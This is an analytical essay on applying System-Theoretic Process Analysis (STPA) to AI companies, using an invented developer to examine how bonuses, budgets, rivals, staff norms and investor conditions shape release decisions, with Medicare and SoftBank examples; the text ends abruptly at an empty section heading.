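# Incentives, competition and culture in STPA hazard analyses of AI organizations

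## What STPA does, and the doubt about its use on organizations

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out in advance how a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for systems in which software, machinery and people interact, and engineers now use it in aviation, carmaking, rail and defence. The standard handbook, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), covers organizations as well as machines. An analyst can treat a company as a set of people who give instructions and get feedback on the results, and then look for ways those instructions could go wrong. Researchers have recently begun to do this for companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. But much of what influences decisions in these companies is not an instruction, such as pay, investors' money, a rival's launch and the habits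 of the staff, and it is unclear how much of this STPA can account for.

### The theory underneath

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's model of why accidents happen. In STAMP, losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whereas older techniques such as fault tree analysis trace an accident back to parts that failed. Control can be inadequate even when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander, one of the handbook's examples, was lost although no part had broken. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed, and it relied on sensors in the legs to detect the landing. Those sensors give false signals when the legs unfold. Engineers could expect this, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

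*Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020), a set of teaching slides, summarizes STAMP as the claim that inadequate control causes accidents. STAMP is a theory with no steps for an analyst to follow, so analysts apply it through two procedures. STPA looks for ways accidents could happen, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) examines an accident that has already happened.

### The four steps at an invented developer

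Suppose an AI developer is called Ostrel. Investors fund it and expect a return. A board appoints the chief executive, who sets budgets and launch targets. The release lead prepares each model and releases it to customers. The safety lead tests the model for dangerous capabilities and can block its release. A regulator can demand test results from the company and fine it, and a rival sells much the same product.

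Real arrangements are more complicated. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Ostrel's safety lead has more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which keeps the example simple by leaving only one person and one action to follow through the method.

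The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A loss is harm to something that stakeholders value and are not willing to lose, such as human life, property or the company's reputation. For Ostrel, two losses are enough: people die or suffer injury (L-1), and infrastructure suffers serious damage (L-2). A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Ostrel's hazard, H-1, is that customers can use a model whose dangerous capabilities exceed the safeguards around it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) presents much the same idea as a rule to enforce: safeguards must match or exceed the capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. H-1 need not end in a loss, because there may be no customer who wants to do harm, but in the worst case there is one. "The tests were rushed" does not belong on the list of hazards,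 because it is a possible cause of H-1, and the analyst looks for causes later.

This first step also fixes the system boundary, the line between the parts the analysis models and their surroundings. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts over which the system's designers have some control. At a nuclear power plant, engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city. Ostrel's staff fall inside the boundary on that advice, but the rival seems to fall outside it because the system's designers don't control what it does.

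The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of feedback loops. Each loop has a controller, which is a person, group, organization or machine that acts on a process to keep it within limits. A control action is anything the controller does or issues to change how the process behaves. Feedback is the information that comes back to the controller. Two parts of the controller connect feedback to control actions. Leveson and Thomas call the first the process model, which is the controller's beliefs about the process and its surroundings. They call the second the control algorithm, which is how the controller turns goals and beliefs into action or, in people, how they decide.

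In the diagram, higher positions represent greater authority. Control actions run down, feedback runs up, and sideways arrows can show other communication between controllers on the same level. At Ostrel, the board sits above the chief executive, who sits above both leads. The safety lead also sits above the release lead, but only for blocking models. The safety lead receives test results and reports of misuse as feedback, which shape a process model that might include the belief that an AI model cannot yet help anyone attack a power grid. The control algorithm might be a rule to block any model that passes a danger threshold without a working safeguard. Leveson and Thomas warn readers not to confuse control with obedience. An arrow means only that a channel exists for sending the instruction, so the block may still fail.

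In the third step, the analyst checks each control action for unsafe control actions (UCAs), which are control actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and all four can apply to the safety lead's block.

| How the action is unsafe | The safety lead's block at Ostrel |
|---|---|
| The controller withholds it | The safety lead does not block a release when the model's dangerous capabilities exceed its safeguards [H-1] |
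| The controller gives it | The safety lead blocks a release when that release would repair a broken safeguard in a model already on sale [H-1] |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The safety lead blocks a release several days after customers have begun to use a model with inadequate safeguards [H-1] |
| The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long | The safety lead lifts the block when the release lead has not yet installed the missing safeguard [H-1] |

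The second row is easy to overlook because blocking sounds cautious. Every entry has five parts: the controller, which of the four types applies, the action, the context and the link to a hazard. The context must describe actual conditions. "When the safety lead thinks the model is harmless" would be a mistake there, because a false belief is a reason for an unsafe action and belongs in the next step. Inverting an entry gives a constraint on the controller. The first row, for example, becomes a requirement to block whenever capabilities exceed safeguards.

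Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. Even if they are right, the claim covers only the ways a given control action can be unsafe. It does not guarantee that the analyst has drawn every control action.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard would arise. Some explain why a controller would act unsafely. The safety lead might hold a false process model, follow a blocking rule with a gap in it, or receive an unsafe instruction from the chief executive. For machines, the analyst also considers physical failure. In other scenarios, the controller acts safely but the action has no effect. The safety lead blocks the release, but the message never reaches the engineer who opens access, or the release lead gives fifty large customers access, calls it a "preview", and maintains that nothing has been released.

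Leveson and Thomas consider listing causes separately the most common mistake at this stage, because a list does not show how causes combine. In a scenario for the first row of the table, the release lead might move a launch two weeks earlier. The testers, short of time, test a version of the model from before its final round of training. The safety lead sees good results, believes that the model's dangerous capabilities remain below the threshold, and does not block the launch.

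That is still unfinished, because when bad information explains an unsafe action, the analyst must also explain the bad information. The handbook illustrates this with a half-written scenario that contains the word "Why?" The release lead may have brought the launch forward because the rival had announced a model for the same week. Investors may also have been about to decide on the next round of funding, and perhaps nobody at Ostrel likes to be known as the person who holds things up.

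### Why apply it to an AI developer

The main reason has to do with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Put crudely, a safety case lists the hazards, gives evidence that each is under control, and concludes that the system is safe enough. That conclusion also depends on the list leaving out no important hazard. Evidence about the listed hazards cannot show that the list is complete, so support for this premise has to come from how the list was drawn up.

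Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reviewed developers' published frameworks. They mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but he found no description of a systematic method for identifying hazards. He argues that without one, nobody can be highly certain that no significant risk has been missed. An analyst who follows all four STPA steps carefully can still miss something, but the method leaves a record that an outsider can check: which control actions the analyst considered, which of the four types of unsafe control action produced no entries, and which hazard each entry traces back to. A workshop seldom leaves a comparable record. STPA also does not determine which losses should count, and Feakins and colleagues point out that it remains unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify.

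Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every causal scenario that the older techniques found, and many more, but they are reporting on their own method. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, relay a more cautious view from the risk assessment literature that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones, and so works best alongside other techniques.

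Koessler and Schuett's review was an early attempt to introduce the method to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as or better than people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They graded ten techniques and "encouraged" the use of STPA, a weaker rating than the "recommended" or "strongly recommended" they gave others. Because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, they advised companies to start with bow tie analysis, which uses a simple diagram to show the causes and consequences of one undesired event and the barriers against each.

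In Koessler and Schuett's illustration of STPA, the system consists of a model in training, the hardware and software for training it, and the people involved. The controllers are engineers, researchers, managers and automated mechanisms. The illustration doesn't include investors or rivals. For competition between companies, Koessler and Schuett used cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how much one event would change the likelihood of others. Their sample events include rivals' model launches and the opening of funding rounds. They may have divided the work this way only for convenience, but as a result they applied STPA only to the inside of the company.

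### The doubt

None of the three reasons for Ostrel's early launch is a command. The rival has no authority over the release lead and may not know the release lead exists. The investors may never have mentioned a date. The dislike of holding things up doesn't come from anyone the analyst could draw as a box.

The block, by contrast, went through the four steps easily. It has a sender, a receiver and a purpose, and it is clear what withholding it or giving it late would mean. It makes almost no sense to ask whether a rival's announcement was "stopped too soon". The third step also works from the arrows in the diagram, so an influence without an arrow gets no row in the table and is left out of the row-by-row check that made STPA attractive for safety cases.

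The handbook supports both sides. Thomas wrote the chapter on procedure, in which downward arrows are commands, control actions always serve a goal, and the ability to influence another component is not necessarily control. Leveson wrote the chapter on theory, in which "control is interpreted broadly". She counts culture, insurance, the courts and individual self-interest among the social controls on safety, and adds that the design of incentives can partly control how people behave. A defender of STPA can also point to the fourth step, where the explanation may include anything that shapes a person's decisions. That seems right, but the rival appeared in the Ostrel scenario only because someone kept asking why, and a tired analyst might well have stopped at the testers.

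The doubt about organizations would remain even if Ostrel sold accounting software. It is separate from the doubt in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which leaves open whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems, in part because developers train such systems on examples instead of specifying them rule by rule. The doubt about organizations matters because accident investigators in other industries keep finding organizational causes of this kind, and the few existing STPA analyses of AI developers may or may not have looked for them. When an analysis leaves out the rival, the fault could lie in STAMP, if the theory cannot represent an influence that nobody commands. It could equally lie in the four steps, if they never prompt the analyst to look for such an influence, or with an analyst who could have included the rival but drew the system boundary around the company alone.

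## When an influence counts as a control action

Leveson uses "control" both for whatever keeps behaviour within safe limits and for something a controller does to a process. A fence around a chemical plant is control in the first sense, but the third step of STPA can't examine it because that step covers only what a controller issues. Pay, rivalry and habit are hard to place in an analysis largely because they are more like the fence than like an order.

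### Control without a controller

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) uses the wider sense, in which controls can work without a human or automated controller, through physical design, procedures such as maintenance, or social controls such as culture and self-interest. Leveson's example of self-interest is the financial crisis, which she dates to 2009. According to an explanation she relays, bankers had reason to limit risks while those risks were their own. When investment banks went public, the risks passed to shareholders, who had little control over the people taking them. On this account, the earlier form of ownership gave bankers a reason to be careful without anyone having to order them to be.

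In Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry, courts, insurers, unions and trade associations are in the same box as government regulators, above the company, and the threat of a lawsuit counts as a constraint on the company just as a regulation does.

Engineers call a control passive when it keeps a system safe merely by being there. Leveson describes a high-power electrical outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door so that opening it cuts the power. An active control for the same outlet would need a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to switch off the power. A habit of speaking up about bad test results at Ostrel would work like the wired door, protecting customers even when no manager was thinking about it. A habit of keeping quiet would give no such protection, so it is not a safety control.

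The comparison is limited because an engineer designed the door. Leveson observes that the safety control structures of social systems often evolve without being designed, though she thinks analysts can still examine and redesign them. A habit that developed without design has no channel that an analyst could draw as an arrow.

### Four conditions and five influences

The narrower sense is easier to define. Leveson takes four conditions for controlling a process from earlier work in systems theory. The controller must have a goal (the goal condition), be able to affect the state of the system (the action condition), be or contain a model of the system (the model condition), and be able to find out the system's state (the observability condition). A thermostat meets all four because it has a temperature to maintain, a heater to switch on, a few rules about how the temperature changes, and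 a sensor. In STAMP, the goal is the safety constraint that the controller must enforce, the model is the process model, the downward arrows represent action, and the upward arrows represent observability.

Leveson offers these conditions as requirements for control, but an analyst can easily use them to sort influences too. The analyst finds the source of an influence and checks whether the source meets each condition.

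Some of the conditions should count more than others. Leveson and Thomas report that a diagram sometimes shows one part of an organization trying to control another without any feedback from it. They treat the missing feedback as a weakness to repair, so a lack of observability makes control poor but does not show that it is absent. The same seems true of a poor model. But if a source has no goal for the process, or no means of affecting it, there is no control, because the source either is not trying to control the process or is unable to.

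Here are five influences on Ostrel. The regulator licenses each release only if the company first hands over its test results. The chief executive pays the release lead a bonus for every model launched on time. The rival launches a competing model. Staff disapprove of colleagues who raise doubts late in a project. The chief executive passes the safety lead in a hallway and remarks that it would be a shame to miss another launch.

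| Influence | Goal | Action | Model | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | Yes, to keep unsafe models off the market | Yes, the regulator can fine Ostrel or refuse the licence | Yes, beliefs about Ostrel's models | Partly, through results that Ostrel itself produces |
| Release bonus | Yes, but the goal is punctuality | Yes | Yes, a belief about how the release lead responds to money | Yes for the date, no for the safeguards |
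| Rival's launch | No, the rival wants customers | Yes, it changes Ostrel's plans | Perhaps | Only what Ostrel makes public |
| Norm against raising doubts | No, nobody holds one on its behalf | It changes behaviour, but no controller acts | No | No |
| Hallway remark | Depends on what the chief executive meant | Yes | Yes | Yes, the launch happens or it doesn't |

The licence condition is an ordinary control action, and so is the bonus if the question is about launch dates. The bonus should also count if the question is about safety, although a strict reading could exclude it because its goal is not a safety constraint. An action can be dangerous because its issuer is aiming at something else. Here the chief executive can see the launch date but not the state of the safeguards, and the analysis should expose that gap in feedback. It helps to apply the test twice, once for what the issuer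 wants to control and once for the hazard.

The rival does not meet the goal condition because it has no goal for Ostrel's behaviour. If it had timed its launch to push Ostrel into a hasty release, it would have such a goal and might meet all four conditions. Only the further requirement of authority, which Leveson and Thomas add, would then exclude it. In their example, a pilot who declares an emergency compels air traffic control to respond but cannot give it orders, so the declaration counts as feedback. Whether the rival's launch counts as a control action may depend on the rival's intent, even though the effect on Ostrel's testers is the same either way. The test classifies an influence without establishing whether it is dangerous enough to analyse.

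The remark has the same problem with intention. If the chief executive meant it as a hint, it was an instruction sent through an informal channel. If the chief executive was just making conversation, there was no instruction, but the safety lead may act as though there had been one. The handbook's loss scenarios include cases like this, where a controller sends nothing and the process responds as if it had. For example, a hydraulic valve fails and an aircraft's brakes come on during take-off without a command. The equivalent at Ostrel is the safety lead lifting a block that nobody asked them to lift.

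### A borderline case: the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* describes it as a voluntary one-page agreement with four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that those controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

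The commitments are signed and fairly specific, but not legally enforceable. The accord could still count as a control action, because STPA does not assume obedience. Leveson and Thomas point out that disobedience is sometimes desirable, as when a pilot departs from an air traffic control instruction to keep the flight safe. The accord counts if it meets the four conditions, which depends on who the controller is.

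If the controller is the White House, its goal is for companies to find and deal with the risks of their own models. Its means of action are limited because a voluntary agreement gives it no penalty to apply, although ABP Live reports that the text leaves open turning some of the provisions into law, which companies may take as a threat. Its ability to observe is even weaker. None of the four layers includes a report to the government, so the accord gives the White House no way to tell whether a company has kept its word. An equally unenforceable pledge that required monthly reports to the government would meet this condition better than a law with no inspections.

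Now suppose the controller is the board committee. It has the same goal, a mandate to see that the company repairs what is broken, and reports from the internal team and the outside auditor from which to form a model. It meets all four conditions, at least on paper. If Ostrel signed, the analyst would do better to draw the accord as new boxes and arrows inside the company than as one arrow from the government. The third step would then produce entries such as "The board committee does not order a repair when the auditor has reported a broken safeguard [H-1]". The analyst would naturally also ask who picks the auditor, presumably the company, and who could disband the committee.

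### Standing pressures and the four types of unsafe control action

Even an influence that passes the test may not fit well in the table of unsafe control actions. The four types suit an act that somebody performs at a particular time, but a pressure lasts for months and its strength can change over that period.

The handbook's method covers actions that last over time. One type of unsafe control action, "stopped too soon or applied too long", applies to continuous actions, and Leveson and Thomas illustrate it with an automatic brake that releases before a landing aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. They also show that engineers could split the braking into a "start" command and a "stop" command, each of which might come too early or too late, and that the analysis would cover the same problems. An analyst can likewise treat a year-round bonus scheme as one long action or as a decision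 to begin it and a decision to end it.

An STPA analysis can also account for the strength of an influence. Leveson and Thomas put the wrong amount under "the controller gives it" rather than in a fifth type. They divide that type into actions that are never safe in the context, actions that are insufficient or excessive, and actions in the wrong direction. The last two apply only when the action has a parameter, such as braking force. For a bonus, the parameter is the sum of money, so an analyst could write: "The chief executive offers a release bonus that exceeds any reward for careful testing when testing is behind schedule [H-1]." The context matters because the same bonus may be harmless in a quarter when the testers finish early.

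The norm against raising doubts cannot be treated this way, whatever its duration or strength, because an entry about it would have no controller to name. The matching constraint, "The norm must not discourage doubts when testing is late", would apply to nobody. Specifying an amount is a problem for a related reason. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" for a limit they do not yet know, meaning that engineers will determine the figure later. Nobody at Ostrel sets how strongly the staff dislike holding things up, so there is no figure to determine.

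When an influence has no issuer, an analyst can instead examine a related act that does. For the rival's launch, the act could be the chief executive's response: "The chief executive does not confirm the planned testing period when a rival announces a launch for the same week [H-1]." For the norm, it could be how someone runs a meeting: "The release lead closes the final review without asking for objections when testers have unresolved doubts [H-1]." Both sentences can be converted into constraints that a person could follow.

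The drawback is that the analysis reduces the pressure to a clause beginning with "when", or omits it. A minor embarrassment and a threat to the company's survival produce the same entry, although the chief executive is far more likely to give in to the second.

### Where an influence can go in the model

A control action is only one of the places available. There are at least six, and each makes the analyst ask something different.

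| Place in the model | Example at Ostrel | What the analyst has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Control action | The regulator imposes the licence condition | When would it be unsafe to impose it, omit it, mistime it or lift it? |
| Goal or control algorithm | The bonus makes the release lead give more weight to dates | Which goals conflict, and which one wins when testing runs late? |
| Process model | The remark leads the safety lead to believe that a block would be unwelcome | Is the belief true, and what would correct it? |
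| Feedback path | The norm keeps testers' doubts from reaching the safety lead | What does somebody know that the controller never hears? |
| Outside input | News of the rival's launch reaches the chief executive | Who receives it, and what should they do with it? |
| Assumption about the surroundings | The test plan presumes that no rival will launch before testing ends | How would anyone notice that this had stopped being true? |

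Most of these places come from the published method. Leveson and Thomas allow a control structure to contain inputs that are neither control nor feedback, and they say that training, procedures and past experience may shape a person's decisions. They do not list pay, but the definition does not exclude it. Leveson goes further in her study of a new safety authority at NASA, which required a context entry for each component of the control structure, including factors that shape the component's behaviour and might stop it from fulfilling its responsibilities. An analyst who followed that practice could record a release lead's bonus in the lead's context entry.

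Analysts could most easily neglect the assumption, because it doesn't have to appear in the diagram. Leveson gives the example of the heart pacemaker, whose designers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed it. Doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children, and the original hazard analysis no longer held. In the handbook, she recommends recording such assumptions and choosing warning signs that would show when one has failed. For the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS, one assumption was that traffic would not exceed 24 aircraft within five nautical miles over the following 20 years. An air traffic authority can check this by counting aircraft. Ostrel could similarly watch for rivals' announcements, although it would probably get far less notice.

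One influence can belong in several places in the analysis. Paying the bonus is a control action by the chief executive. The bonus's effect on the release lead's decisions belongs in their control algorithm, and if it also gives them a reason to play down poor test results, it affects a feedback path. The board could therefore change the scheme, move the decision on dates to someone who earns no bonus, or have the testers report directly to the safety lead. An analyst who records the bonus in only one place will probably find only one of these remedies.

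Mislabeling an influence may do less harm than leaving it out. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference to the results. An analyst who labels a control action as feedback will miss it in the third step, but should find the same scenario in the fourth, which covers missing and delayed feedback. This doesn't help with an influence that the analyst never drew.

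### Whether the idea of control excludes anything

A sceptic could object that if culture, self-interest, insurance and the courts are all forms of control, it is hard to think of an influence on human behaviour that isn't one. In the handbook, Leveson says that STAMP omits no causes. But then "inadequate control caused the accident" is true of every accident, and no investigation could produce evidence against it. A theory that fits the rival, the bonus and the hallway remark equally well might explain little about any of them.

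The four conditions exclude some influences. The norm is not a control action under them, and the rival's launch is not one unless the rival means to steer Ostrel. The theory can still account for the rival without calling it a controller. Leveson says that accidents occur when the system does not adequately control component failures, harmful interactions or outside disturbances. A rival's launch can be such a disturbance, like a gust of wind on an aircraft, and the analyst can then ask why Ostrel's testing did not withstand it.

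Placing an influence in a STAMP control structure matters for the questions it raises, since analysts don't use STAMP to predict accidents from the word "control" alone. A specific placement, such as "the norm blocks a feedback path from the testers to the safety lead", leads the analyst to ask what the testers know and how else the safety lead could learn it. Calling the norm "a form of inadequate control" raises no such questions. This seems a good defence of STPA as a method, but it somewhat weakens the case for STAMP as a theory, which starts to look more like a way of organizing an inquiry than a claim about accidents that evidence could refute.

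The defence also relies on the analyst choosing a good placement. Two competent analysts could put the bonus in different parts of the model and identify different scenarios. The four steps include no guidance on which part to choose and no instruction to try more than one.

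## Pay, budgets and investor funding

Money is the easiest of these influences to include in an STPA analysis because someone decides what a bonus is for, how large a budget is or when an investment arrives, and can usually change the terms later. The analyst can name that decision-maker as a controller and examine the decision as a control action, which is harder to do with a staff habit or a rival's launch.

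Ostrel pays a release bonus after the launch, when the payment can no longer affect it. The promise of the bonus influences the release lead, so the control action is setting the bonus terms rather than paying the bonus.

### A bonus that depends on a launch date

Suppose Ostrel's board takes over setting the release lead's bonus from the chief executive. For the next model, the board promises $90,000 if customers have access by 1 June and nothing if they get it later. The hazard is still H-1, a model on sale with inadequate safeguards.

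| How the action is unsafe | The board's bonus terms at Ostrel |
|---|---|
| The controller withholds it | The board does not tie the bonus to a launch date when the release would repair a broken safeguard in a model already on sale [H-1] |
| The controller gives it | The board ties the bonus to a launch date when the safety lead depends on the release lead for news of late faults [H-1] |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The board ties the bonus to a launch date before the safety lead has estimated how long testing will take [H-1] |
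| The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long | The board keeps the bonus tied to the original date when testing has overrun by three weeks [H-1] |

A bonus for meeting a deadline can serve safety when the overdue work is a repair, as in the first row. The table therefore does not support banning all date bonuses.

A loss scenario for the second row must explain why a sensible board would set such terms. Every month the board sees the planned launch date and the spending, but no list of open faults. Its members know that the safety lead can block any release, so they conclude that the release lead's pay cannot put customers at risk. They don't know that the safety lead finishes testing two weeks before a launch and hears about later faults only from the release lead. When a fault appears in those two weeks, the release lead has a reason to keep quiet about it, and the safety lead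 does not block the release. The constraint is that the board must not tie anyone's pay to a launch date if the safety lead can learn about some faults only from that person.

For the fourth row, suppose testing overruns and 1 June becomes hard to meet. The board next meets in July, and nobody else may change the bonus terms. In late May the release lead discovers that the filter that stops dangerous requests fails under heavy traffic. The release lead understands the danger and knows that company rules require a report, but thinks a report might delay the launch, so they say nothing and plan to repair the filter the week after the launch. The safety lead, who tested the filter under light traffic, does not block the release. The constraint is that when a hazard report postpones a launch, the board must postpone the bonus date by the same period. An outsider could check this by reading the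 release lead's contract, which would not be possible with an instruction to ignore the money.

### What a report costs the release lead

A hypothetical example illustrates how strongly the terms discourage a report. Suppose the release lead sees a 40% chance that reporting the filter fault will delay the launch past 1 June, and no chance of a delay otherwise. If the lead stays silent, they will receive the full $90,000 bonus. If they report the fault, they have a 60% chance of receiving it, for an average of $54,000. Reporting therefore costs the lead $36,000 in expectation, which is the bonus multiplied by the added chance of missing the date.

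The cost of reporting a fault also rises with its seriousness, because serious faults are more likely to delay a launch. A small fault with a 5% chance of causing a delay would cost $4,500 to report, and a serious one with a 90% chance would cost $81,000. The bonus therefore most strongly discourages reports of serious faults, which are the ones the safety lead most needs.

Moving the bonus date, as the second constraint requires, brings the lead's cost of reporting a hazard down to zero. Other obvious remedies work less well. Ostrel could reclaim the bonus if it later discovered a concealed fault, but on these figures the lead would still expect to earn more by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was below 40%. Discovery may also come too late to matter. *Risky Rewards*, a book on company bonuses and safety, notes that business unit leaders may hold a post for only a couple of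 years and leave before the results of their cost-cutting show. Ostrel could instead pay $36,000 for each hazard report, but staff would then profit from reporting trivial faults that delay nothing. Leveson and Thomas suggest anonymous reporting where people fear that others will use a report against them, but it would not help here because the lead loses the money when the launch slips, whoever made the report.

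The arithmetic gives a figure for the strength of the lead's incentive to stay silent, which the table of unsafe control actions leaves out. We can't use it to predict whether the lead will stay silent, because many people would report the fault even if it cost them far more, and the lead might also fear dismissal.

In the second scenario, the bonus changes the release lead's control algorithm, giving the release date more weight when it conflicts with a report. The lead's process model is still accurate, because the lead knows that the filter fails. The chief executive has told staff to report every fault, the safety lead's blocking rule is sound, and the board has never asked for silence, so an auditor who compared each order with the safety rules would find nothing to correct.

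In practice, the belief might also change. Leveson and Thomas describe "defensive avoidance", in which people disbelieve or ignore information they do not want to hear. A lead with $90,000 at stake could come to sincerely believe that heavy traffic is unlikely. The analyst should write this as a separate scenario because the remedy is different. Better traffic forecasts might correct a false belief, but they would make no difference to a lead who already understands the fault.

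### Rewards and budgets in the handbook

The handbook's chapter on organizations contains a similar case, about an example company whose projects run late and need expensive rework. The case covers the quality of the company's engineering in general, including safety. Managers answer for schedule and cost. The company rewards heroic last-minute rescues but gives little reward for "first time quality", which means work that needs few later changes to fix deficiencies. Leveson and Thomas say such problems are fairly common in industry.

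One requirement in the analysis is that the company reward project managers for first-time quality, and a footnote warns that bonuses for meeting timelines can lower quality. Another is that it reward managers for honest and thorough reviews of finished projects. One weakness in the company's current practices, compared with these requirements, is that project managers earn greater rewards for schedule and budget performance than for quality and safety. In the chapter on safety management, Leveson says an organization's leaders are responsible for engineering its incentive structure.

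In the handbook's procedure for organizations, analysts first interview staff about what goes wrong, then agree on the culture the company wants and write requirements. They then draw the control structure and trace each requirement to the people responsible for it. They use formal STPA last, "where useful". The interviews and tracing have therefore revealed the problem with rewards before anyone writes a table of unsafe control actions. This is good evidence that the method's developers take pay seriously, but weak evidence that the four steps would find a harmful bonus. An analyst who drew Ostrel's control structure from an organization chart, without interviewing anyone, might never learn that the bonus existed.

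In the same chapter, the example company often leaves risk reduction unfunded and off the main schedule, so Leveson and Thomas require it to fund that work and keep some spare time and money for surprises. Elsewhere in the handbook, Thomas counts managers' setting of priorities as a less direct form of control, and a budget sets priorities. A budget decision can go into the table as easily as a bonus can: "The chief executive cuts the testing budget when the new model needs more tests than the last one [H-1]."

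Unlike the bonus, which changes what the release lead wants to do, a small budget limits what the safety lead can do. The safety lead may order the right tests and find that the testers lack the computing power to run them. In STPA, this is a scenario in which a controller acts safely but the action has no effect, so telling the safety lead to be more careful would not help.

### A penalty with measured effects

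When quality must be rewarded, someone still has to choose how to measure it. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, faced this choice with its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which became law in 2010. Under the programme, a hospital loses money if too many of its patients are readmitted soon after discharge. *Reducing Heart Failure Hospital Readmissions* defines a readmission as any admission within 30 days of discharge, to the same hospital or another one. Medicare compares each hospital's rate with the national average for similar hospitals.

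The penalties began in October 2012 with a maximum of 1% of a hospital's Medicare inpatient payments, which rose to 3% in fiscal year 2015 and stayed there, according to *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals*. The programme at first counted only readmissions after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added other conditions. But the reduction applies to Medicare's payments for all of a hospital's inpatients. A hospital due $100 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care could therefore lose up to $3 million, even if few of its patients had the listed conditions.

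The penalty clearly qualifies as a control action. Medicare has a goal, a means of acting and data on readmissions. It also has a process model in which a high readmission rate indicates poor care, especially in how a hospital prepares patients for discharge. But the feedback is slow. Medicare based the first penalties on claims from July 2008 to June 2011, so hospitals lost money over readmissions that all happened before the penalties began, and about half or more of those readmissions happened before the law existed.

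Readmissions fell. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, a study of Medicare patients from 2006 to 2014, calls the reductions substantial. *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, a paper on heart failure patients in Western Australia, cites evidence that the American reductions were smaller than anticipated.

Researchers disagree about whether the programme caused some patients' deaths. A hospital can lower its readmission rate by preparing patients better for going home or by turning away people who need a bed, and the rate alone does not show which it did. The 2006–2014 study found no evidence that the programme had increased deaths. Deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose among heart failure and pneumonia patients, but they were already rising before the government announced the programme, and the trend did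 not change at the announcement or when the penalties started.

Other results are mixed. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a review, summarizes work by de Lancer Julnes and Choi on 124,287 records of heart failure patients. After adjusting for patients' risks, they found fewer readmissions but significantly higher mortality during the penalty phase. For heart attacks, *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reports that deaths after discharge among Black patients fell about 1.5 percentage points below the level predicted from earlier trends, while deaths among white patients stayed close to the prediction. Readmissions followed similar trends in both groups, so a hospital's readmission rate seems to be a poor guide to how many of its patients survive. All this evidence is observational, and much of it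 depends on what researchers assume would have happened without the programme.

An STPA analyst could act before this dispute is settled, because the method works from worst cases. The entry "Medicare applies the penalty when a hospital can lower its rate by refusing patients who need admission" only has to describe something possible. It leads to a sensible constraint, that Medicare must also monitor deaths after discharge. But a regulator deciding whether to keep the penalty would need to know how often hospitals refuse such patients and whether better discharge care prevents more deaths than refusals cause, and the analysis doesn't estimate either.

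### Conditions on an investment

Investors can attach conditions to their money, much as a board can to a bonus. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, some of it from co-investors. According to its annual report (SoftBank, 2025), the first $10 billion closed in April. The second payment, planned for December, would be up to $30 billion, but only $10 billion if certain conditions were not met.

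Fortune (2025) described one such condition, citing a person with knowledge of the deal: SoftBank could reduce its own total contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its corporate restructuring by the end of the year. Verdict, relaying a report by The Information, added that the restructuring was meant to make an eventual public listing possible. SoftBank ultimately paid in full. Its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) dates the final payment to 26 December and puts the resulting stake at about 11%.

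The condition fits the form of a control action very well because it had an issuer, a sum of money, a deadline and an outcome that SoftBank could observe. Fortune noted that it gave OpenAI an incentive to change its legal structure quickly. But the deadline applied only to that change, so citing it as a case of an investor rushing a model launch would be a mistake.

An analyst should examine whether the restructuring can change who oversees whom, because the investor's condition would then alter the control structure itself. Leveson observes in the handbook that most accidents follow some kind of change, and advises companies to evaluate how planned changes, including organizational ones, would affect safety. If an investor set Ostrel a similar condition, one entry might be: "The investor makes a payment conditional on restructuring by December when Ostrel has not settled who will oversee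 the safety lead afterwards [H-1]." Because the date is known, Ostrel could treat it as what Leveson calls a signpost, a future event that prompts people to check whether their safety assumptions still hold.

### Where the form fails

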